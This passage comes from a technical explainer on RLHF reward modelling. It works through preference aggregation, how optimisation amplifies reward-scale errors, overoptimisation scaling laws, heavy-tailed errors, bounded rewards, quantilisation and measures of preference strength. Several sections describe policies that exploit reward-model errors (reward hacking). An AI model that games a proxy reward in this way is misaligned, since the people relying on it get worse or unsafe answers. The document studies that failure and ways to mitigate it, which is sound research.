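$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose A})}{P(\text{all types choose B})} = \prod_i \frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)} = e^{\sum_i \Delta_i}.$$

If Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 2 when A is chosen over B, they agree on A 8.7% of the time and on B 23.7% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first rate to the second is −1, which is their total gain. In the length experiment, training on unanimous labels alone raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, developers who do this discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three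 types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard those comparisons.

Asking people about different trade-offs can reveal more than repeating a question. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe each response by a list of features $\phi$ and each person by a list of weights $\theta$, so her utility is $\theta \cdot \phi$. Her choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their features, $q$. She picks the first if $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$. If developers can ask about differences in every direction, and choose the direction at random, then

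$$\mathbb{E}\big[q \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \ge 0\}\big] = c\,\theta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if she picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the same positive number for everyone. Averaging over many people who each answer one question therefore gives $c$ times their average weights, which is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound of about $\eta/2$, because the model assumes that everyone's weight vector has length 1, so nobody can care more than anyone else about everything at once. If a third of people had weights ten times as large, they would give the same answers as before, and the method would underestimate their influence on the average.

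One answer per person still can't show how unequal the results would be. If half the population has weights $\theta$ and the other half has exactly opposite weights, every question splits people evenly, whatever $\theta$ is. Ge and colleagues prove that developers can identify the whole distribution of weights by asking each person for two comparisons, or by asking each person once whether a preference exceeds a given strength, for almost any threshold. Developers could then also take equality into account, or choose a set of responses so that most people like at least one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that average preferences can be identified from anonymous choices and response times, under a specific model of how people decide.

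A choice among three responses also contains information that pairwise choices don't. If commuters split evenly on every pair of a car, a red bus and a blue bus, they could still choose the car half the time or a third of the time when all three are available, depending on whether people who like one bus also like the other. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution, choices among three options identify the averages, spreads and correlations, up to a common scale and shift. Pairwise choices can't identify all of these. If 69% of people prefer one option to another, the average utility gap is half the gap's standard deviation, but the average could be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

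Assuming that utilities are normally distributed may make the problem easier than it is in reality. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, an option that wins more than half of its comparisons with another always has the higher average utility. This is not true of the population in which 65% gain 2.48 from A and 35% lose 8. A model that assumes normal utilities would recommend A there, even though A has the lower average utility.

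## How does optimisation amplify errors in the reward scale?

Suppose the reference policy answers the paracetamol question with A (the dangerous dose, misspelt) 50% of the time, B (the dangerous dose, spelled correctly) 40% of the time and C (the right dose) 10% of the time. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the chance of C after training is

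$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2}}{0.5 + 0.4\,e + 0.1\,e^{2}} = 32\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.1\,e^{6}}{0.5 + 0.4\,e + 0.1\,e^{6}} = 96\%,$$

depending on whether the scores are (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 6). The ranking is the same in both cases.

Best-of-n sampling gives the same result with either set of scores because it needs only a ranking of the responses to each prompt. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. With $n = 4$, it returns C unless all four draws miss it, so the chance of C is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. Because it chooses on each prompt separately, it never gives up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. But it uses the same $n$ whether the task is to fix a typo or a dose, and it does badly when the ranking is wrong.

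### Errors in order, gaps and extremes

Suppose the true utilities of answers A, B and C are 0, 1 and 6. A reward model could put the answers in the wrong order, for example by scoring them (0, 2, 1). It could get the order right but the gaps wrong, with scores of (0, 1, 2). Or it could score all three correctly but give a score of 20 to D, a string of nonsense that the reference policy produces once in a million responses. The table shows what happens as optimisation becomes stronger.

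| Error | Outcome | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Chance of C | 9% | 7% | 0.001% | 7% | almost 0% |
| Wrong gaps | Chance of C | 19% | 32% | over 99.9% | 34% | 99.9% |
| No error | Chance of C | 63% | 96% | over 99.9% | 34% | 99.9% |
| Wrong extreme | Chance of D | 0.7% | 92% | almost 100% | 0.0004% | 0.006% |

An error in the order can be harmless at first. Average utility under the reference policy is 1. If the reward model wrongly ranks B above C, best-of-n with $n = 3$ raises average utility to 1.33, because B mostly replaces A, which has lower utility. As $n$ grows, B replaces C as well, so average utility falls to 1.06 with $n = 8$ and almost exactly 1 with $n = 64$, even though the score keeps rising.

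Errors in the gaps behave differently. Scoring C at 2 instead of 6 makes the odds of C over B too low by a factor of $e^{4/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 2 and about 55 when $\beta$ is 1. On a single prompt, however, the error has almost no effect when $\beta$ is very small, because the policy gives the top response almost every time whatever the gaps are.

The damage remains when the policy has to trade one outcome against another. Suppose the network can only shift between two behaviours, which the reference policy follows equally often. The first always gives B, and the second gives C 30% of the time and A 70% of the time. The second has the higher average utility, 1.8 against 1, but its average under scores of (0, 1, 2) is only 0.6. Training on those scores reduces its share from 50% to 40% when $\beta$ is 1 and to 2% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Correct scores would have raised its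 share to 69% and over 99.9%, respectively.

The effects of extreme errors are the most sensitive to $\beta$: halving $\beta$ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of nonsense from 0.7% to 92%. Best-of-n limits these errors because it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Raising the score of D from 20 to 2,000 would not change which response best-of-n selects.

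### Measuring overoptimisation

The standard experiments on this subject are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

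The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back where it started 2.7 times as far out. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

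The gold score declined more slowly when the proxies were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

Best-of-n (BoN) uses only the ranking, so its decline must come from errors in the order, and better-calibrated gaps between scores would not have helped. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores after the experiments because labels that always favour the higher gold score contain no information about how close a comparison was. They note that this rescaling "does not affect BoN at all".

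Random noise can't explain the decline either, at least if it is independent of quality and both are normally distributed. In that case, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in gold score of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so this error alone never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

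The KL penalty is the most popular safeguard against overoptimisation, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). However, Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better in their experiments than stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at the same distance from the initial policy. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

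Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they found the value of $n$ or $\beta$ at which the gold score peaked.

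The peak gain grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best-of-n results, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, but it did significantly worse for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless.

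Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If a share $q$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, no method that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}.$$

Developers who let $K$ grow much faster than $\log M$ therefore take on more risk without raising the limit on what they can gain. The pattern was the same for best-of-n and for reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$, even when Bradley-Terry noise reversed about a third of the labels. The shortage of data thus limits both methods in much the same way, although only reweighting uses the gaps between rewards. But Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so their experiment leaves out any errors that training would add.

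### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty may fail to discourage a policy from exploiting errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

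Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could behave like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise give responses that score above 1,000. This raises the average reward by more than 10. The reference policy gives such responses once in a billion, so the KL divergence is about

$$0.01 \cdot \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \cdot \log 0.99 = 0.15.$$

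The policy could instead give responses that score above a million once in every 100,000 times. The average reward still rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The policy can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. If the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

These policies may be no more useful than the reference policy. If utility itself is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence must have almost the same average utility as the reference policy, so the extra reward comes entirely from errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, provided that there is no limit to how good a response can be.

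Requiring errors to be independent of quality is a demanding condition. Suppose quality is normally distributed and scores are correct except for responses of middling quality, whose errors average zero but vary twice as much as quality does. Nearly all responses with extreme scores are then of middling quality, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving quality, even though the errors are light-tailed.

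The theorem shows that bad policies with high reward and low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. When they searched for text that one of the reward models overrated, they reached only a modest score. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13. They suggest that the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on quality.

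In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made training much worse by changing only the gaps between rewards. To create heavy tails, they replaced each proxy score $r$ with $|r|^\kappa$ and kept its sign. This preserves the order of all responses, but with $\kappa = 8$ it turns scores of (0, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 256). They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the new scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. With a KL penalty and $\kappa$ at 6, 8 or 10, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising.

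Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence prevented the collapse. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average instead, so a rare response that becomes vastly more likely has a large effect. The Rényi divergences for the two policies with heavy-tailed rewards are 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty rises rather than falls when the policy exploits rarer responses.

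With a limit on Rényi divergence of order 2, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and never gives responses whose reward is below the threshold. If responses A, B, C and D score 0, 1, 6 and 20 and the threshold is 0, the policy gives B 40% of the time, C 60% and D 0.002%. Reward gaps still affect the probabilities, but in proportion to their size instead of exponentially.

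### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Strong optimisation can have unwelcome effects even when the scores contain no errors. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where minority preferences almost disappear from a model's output. If 51% of people prefer one response to another, a policy that only maximises reward always gives the response the majority prefers.

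A KL penalty softens this but may not prevent it. If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, a response preferred by a 51% majority rises to 60% of outputs, and one preferred by a 60% majority rises to 98%. With $\beta = 1$, the response preferred by 60% makes up exactly 60% of outputs, but only because the reference policy was evenly split. If the reference policy had produced that response 90% of the time, the trained policy would produce it 93% of the time.

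Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The best policy then produces each response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so if people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, the two appear in a 60:40 ratio. In practice they apply the bonus only to text that resembles natural language, so that it doesn't encourage gibberish. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Because the method is designed to reduce this divergence, the result shows that it works as intended, but not that people prefer its answers.

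The method depends on the unit of the reward. If the reward model doubled every score, a response that should appear 60% of the time would appear 69% of the time. Matching preferences is also undesirable when people disagree because some are mistaken. If 10% of annotators choose a dangerous dose, a chatbot shouldn't recommend it to 10% of users.

### Log-sigmoid and bounded rewards

Developers can also change the scores before training on them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward with

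$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that is good enough. Well below this level, $u$ rises almost one for one with $r$. Well above it, $u$ hardly rises at all. Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01.

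The transformation keeps the ranking without treating equal gaps in log-odds as equally valuable. It relies instead on the assumption that improvements stop mattering once a response is good enough, so the result depends heavily on where developers set this reference level. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 6, the step from B to C shrinks from 5 to 0.7 with a reference level of 1, but only to 4.3 with a reference level of 6. A low reference level would therefore hide most of the benefit of correcting the dose.

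Wang and colleagues used the score of a refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the initial model's scores as the reference for helpfulness. Policies trained on the transformed scores won more comparisons with the initial model at every level of KL divergence. They were also less likely to rely on features that the reward model scored too highly, such as list formatting. Neither subtracting the reference score nor applying the log-sigmoid function improved results on its own.

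The transformation also changes how scores for different qualities add up. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total, because the second response's higher harmlessness score offsets its lower helpfulness score. With transformed scores and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 1.8. This is the right ratio if the goal is a response that is good in both respects and the two judgments are independent.

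*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference response. IPO also maximises a win rate, but without a reward model.

Bounding the reward removes the advantage of extreme scores. Suppose responses A, B, C and D score 0, 1, 6 and 20, and B is the reference response. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained on the bounded reward gives C 97% of the time and D only 0.001% of the time. The policy trained on raw scores with $\beta = 1$ gave D 92% of the time.

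Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on differently transformed rewards and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge the results. The table shows each policy's length-corrected win rate against the reference policy on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and its score on the MT-Bench benchmark.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
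| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

These figures come from the end of training, when the worst policies had passed their peak, so stopping earlier would have made the contrast smaller. Clipping may have failed because its limits rise with the average score, so the policy can always gain more by raising that average. The log-sigmoid reward did much better than the raw score but not clearly better than no training, which is less encouraging than the results Wang and colleagues reported.

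Bounded rewards can also be wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where a few huge gains and losses account for much of the total. With a bounded reward, the agent would have almost no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Developers who bound the reward assume that very large gaps in reward are more likely to be errors than real differences.

### Normalising within a group

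Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several responses to each prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores but removes their original unit. For a group containing one each of A, B and C, scores of (0, 1, 2) become (−1.2, 0, 1.2) and scores of (0, 1, 6) become (−0.9, −0.5, 1.4).

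Normalisation also limits extreme scores. If one of eight responses scores 20 and the others score 0, its normalised reward is 2.6, the same as if it had scored 2,000. Large scores can destabilise methods that train a separate network to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues found that their sigmoid reward helped these methods more than it helped GRPO. But Zhang and colleagues observed the collapse from heavy-tailed scores while using GRPO, which suggests that normalisation alone is not enough.

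GRPO's normalisation discards the common unit across prompts. Scores of (0, 0.1, 0.2) on a question of style produce the same normalised rewards as scores of (0, 10, 20) on a medical question. GRPO therefore treats a typical difference on one prompt as being as important as a typical difference on another. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that no method can recover the right weights across prompts from ordinal labels, but normalisation would discard those weights even if developers had measured them another way.

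### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses only the ranking and limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The system chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's responses, ranked by score. With $q = 0.25$, it gives C 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, whether the scores are (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 6).

No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the nonsense response D once in a million times, a system with $q = 0.25$ produces it at most four times in a million, however high its score. This limit holds even if the reward model is inaccurate, but it only protects users if the reference policy is reasonably safe. If the reference policy gives the dangerous dose B 90% of the time and the reward model ranks B above C, a system with $q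 = 0.25$ always gives B.

Choosing a smaller $q$ gives the reward model more influence and weakens the guarantee. Kwa and colleagues analysed a closely related procedure, which accepts only responses that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have sufficiently heavier tails, average utility eventually falls back to that of the reference policy, because nearly all the accepted responses score highly through error. If independent errors have light enough tails, average utility keeps rising. Best-of-$n$ is similar to quantilisation with $q$ of roughly $1/n$, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that quantilisation would also do worse if $q$ were too small.

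## Can the strength of preferences be measured directly?

Bounding or normalising rewards limits the damage from wrong gaps between scores, but developers still don't know what the gaps should be. They could try asking people how strongly they prefer one response to another, or looking for signs of that strength in how people answer.

### Graded labels

The simplest approach is to offer annotators more than two answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let annotators comparing two responses call one "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Annotators could reject both as invalid but could not call them equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

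These grades are still ordinal. "Much better" is stronger than "slightly better", but the annotator doesn't say by how much, so developers have to supply the numbers. Let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for the three grades, and let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Two common losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

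The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the rewards of two responses when the preference is stronger. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response, and everyone calls their favourite "much better". The best-fitting gap is then 3.7, compared with 1.8 if everyone says "slightly better" and 1.1 under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The scaled loss counts a "much better" label three times. If everyone gives the same grade, the best-fitting reward gap is the same as under the ordinary loss. But if 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find B much better, the ordinary loss puts A ahead by 0.41 and the scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.69. The scaled loss therefore weighs people's preferences against each other, assuming that "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better" for everyone. If a network can't fit every pair, the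 scaled loss also makes it prioritize the strong preferences.

Developers can also treat a grade as a probability. Liu, Pan and colleagues (*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, 2024) suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, which makes the target reward gap 1.1. They simulated labels with an existing reward model and found that using five grades instead of two raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0%. But a grade defined this way doesn't measure how strongly people prefer a response, only how many of them do.

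### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Wang and colleagues also had ratings of each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, so they could compare the two kinds of data fairly. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data and loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
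| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

Ratings did about as well as the best use of comparisons, and combining the two did better. Moving the best model's weights further in the direction of its last training stage raised its accuracy to 94.1%. Ratings and comparisons may complement each other because ratings are coarse. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

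Using the grades made little difference to trained policies. Policies trained with DPO scored 52.8 with the ordinary loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. RewardBench tests only which of two responses ranks higher, so none of these results shows which scores best reflect the strength of preferences.

Ratings also don't show which prompts matter more, because a perfectly helpful answer gets the top rating whether the question is about a font or a drug dose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to give scores an absolute meaning. This changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size.

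### Learning where each grade begins

Instead of assigning the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the grades, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn from the data how large a gap each grade represents. They use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. An annotator perceives the gap $\Delta$ with some logistic noise and picks the grade whose interval contains the result. If grade $k$ begins at the threshold $\zeta_k$, its probability is

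$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta).$$

Suppose "slightly better" begins at 0.5, "better" at 2 and "much better" at 4. If the true reward gap is 3, the annotator says "better" 46% of the time, "much better" 27% and "slightly better" 19%. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades as likely as possible. It also penalises large thresholds. Without this penalty, if every gap already fell in the right interval, training could keep lowering the loss by repeatedly doubling all the rewards and thresholds.

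The experiments covered three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version that used the same thresholds in both directions had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, compared with 4 for a method with hand-picked numbers. On new pairs, one such model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. A model trained with the margin loss and given thresholds afterwards did so 16.1% and 48.7% of the time.

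Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranks a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores is 87% smaller than for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This is hard to interpret, because multiplying every score by 0.13 would have the same effect. In another test, they shifted up to 100% of the grades by one level, and average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that RewardBench is a poor test of whether a model has learned how strong preferences are.

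### Comparisons of comparisons

Annotators can also judge which of two preferences is stronger, without assigning grades. For example, they can judge whether correcting the dose is a bigger improvement than correcting the spelling. Alt's theory of utility differences starts from such judgments, which determine a cardinal scale if the set of options is rich enough. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so these judgments can supply the weights across prompts that ordinary labels lack.

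Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, adapted the idea from MACBETH, a method that decision analysts have used since the 1990s. If $\Delta_s$ is the gap for the stronger preference and $\Delta_w$ the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_s - \Delta_w).$$

Training treats $\Delta_w$ as a fixed number at each step, since otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also limit $\Delta_w$ to a fixed range to keep training stable. A thousand comparisons can form almost half a million pairs, but they used only twice as many pairs as comparisons, and using many more made the results worse.

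They first derived the labels from scores that language models had given to responses. When they chose pairs so that every comparison appeared equally often as the stronger one, the trained model ranked 80% of test pairs correctly, and a larger reward model scored its responses higher than those of ordinary DPO 58% of the time. With randomly chosen pairs, the trained model ranked only 71% of test pairs correctly, but its responses scored higher than ordinary DPO's 62% of the time. The first model ranked more pairs correctly but produced worse responses because it had gained accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

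In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger. The policy trained on these judgments beat ordinary DPO 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy that used the score differences as margins. The methods did about equally well on RewardBench. No people took part in either experiment. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people would find comparing preferences easier than assigning numbers, but an annotator would have to read four responses, often to two different prompts.

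### Response times

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and recording their speed costs almost nothing. The usual model of this is drift-diffusion, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold $a$ in favour of one option. The evidence drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap $\Delta$, with random fluctuations. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 if she chooses the second, and let $T$ be the time she takes to decide. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the model's predictions that

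$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \tanh(a\Delta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{\Delta}{a}.$$

Choices in this model follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a choice sharpness of $2a$. If $a$ is 1 and the gap grows from 3 to 6, fewer than three choices in a thousand change, but the average decision time halves. Decision times are therefore most useful where choices are nearly unanimous, because those choices contain little information about the strength of preferences.

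The researchers first make a rough estimate $\tilde\Delta$ from choices alone and estimate the average decision time $t$ for each pair. They then choose $\Delta$ to minimise the average of

$$\big(Y - t\Delta - (T - t)\tilde\Delta\big)^2.$$

The last term cancels most of the effect of errors in $t$ and $\tilde\Delta$. In tests that included comparisons of images, this loss recovered rewards more accurately than a loss based on choices alone, but the researchers simulated the response times with the same drift-diffusion model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model to prove that response times can help a reward model adapt to new people from a few examples, when choices alone are not enough in general.

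The threshold can differ from person to person. If two annotators have equally strong preferences but one is more cautious and has a threshold twice as high, her preferences will look twice as strong as the other's when estimated from choices alone, and half as strong when estimated from the ratio of choices to times. Sawarni and colleagues also have to subtract the time people spend taking in the options from response times, and for text, that time may depend on the text itself.

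*ResponseRank* avoids some of these problems by comparing times only within one annotator's work. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. In a test on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, the response times did not help. One possible reason is that the recorded times included time spent answering further questions, such as why the annotator preferred a response.

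The same method can use other signs of preference strength. Using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement is a choice frequency, so it may not reflect importance.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would happily pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and said this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In some of the data, improvements are instead valued relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

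The amounts become target gaps. For a payment $w$, the researchers train the reward model to minimise

$$\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - w\big)^2.$$

If an annotator would pay £1 to correct the spelling and £5 to correct the dose, answers A, B and C score 0, 1 and 6. The version without a reward model replaces each reward with $h$, the scaled log-probability ratio from DPO. Its loss is the IPO loss with the payment as the target instead of one half.

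In the first of three experiments, the researchers took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could compare the models as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, and training on choices 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 91.7% of the time and training on choices 33.3%. (Both could be right if the annotator was indifferent.) This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs across prompts. However, choices alone were usually enough, and the researchers had piloted several designs before expanding the one that looked promising.

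The second experiment used a reward model instead of people to provide the labels. One 7-billion-parameter language model learned from the exact differences in reward, and another learned only which response scored higher. The first model's gain in average reward over the starting model was 50% larger, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. Its advantage was greatest for large differences in reward. The labels contained no human error, so the result shows how useful perfect measurements of preference strength would be.

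The third experiment trained the same language model on the real payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favoured the response that annotators preferred.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
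| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models did little better than chance overall, and both lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time. Training on payments raised the score on substance by 2.4 points and lowered the score on style by 11.1. The method should make this trade if substance matters more, and the weighted results suggest it was worthwhile. But one set of weights came from the same kind of payments the model had trained on, and the gain with Claude's weights was only 3 points. The results also varied with the KL penalty weight. With $\beta = 0.01$, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred response in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for the other model. With $\beta = 0.25$, both favoured it in only 34%.

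### What a payment measures

The annotators never had to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that hypothetical amounts are usually not very different from real ones. If people doubled every amount because the money wasn't real, the relative sizes would stay the same, but if they exaggerated more about safety than about style, the trade-offs between the two would be wrong.

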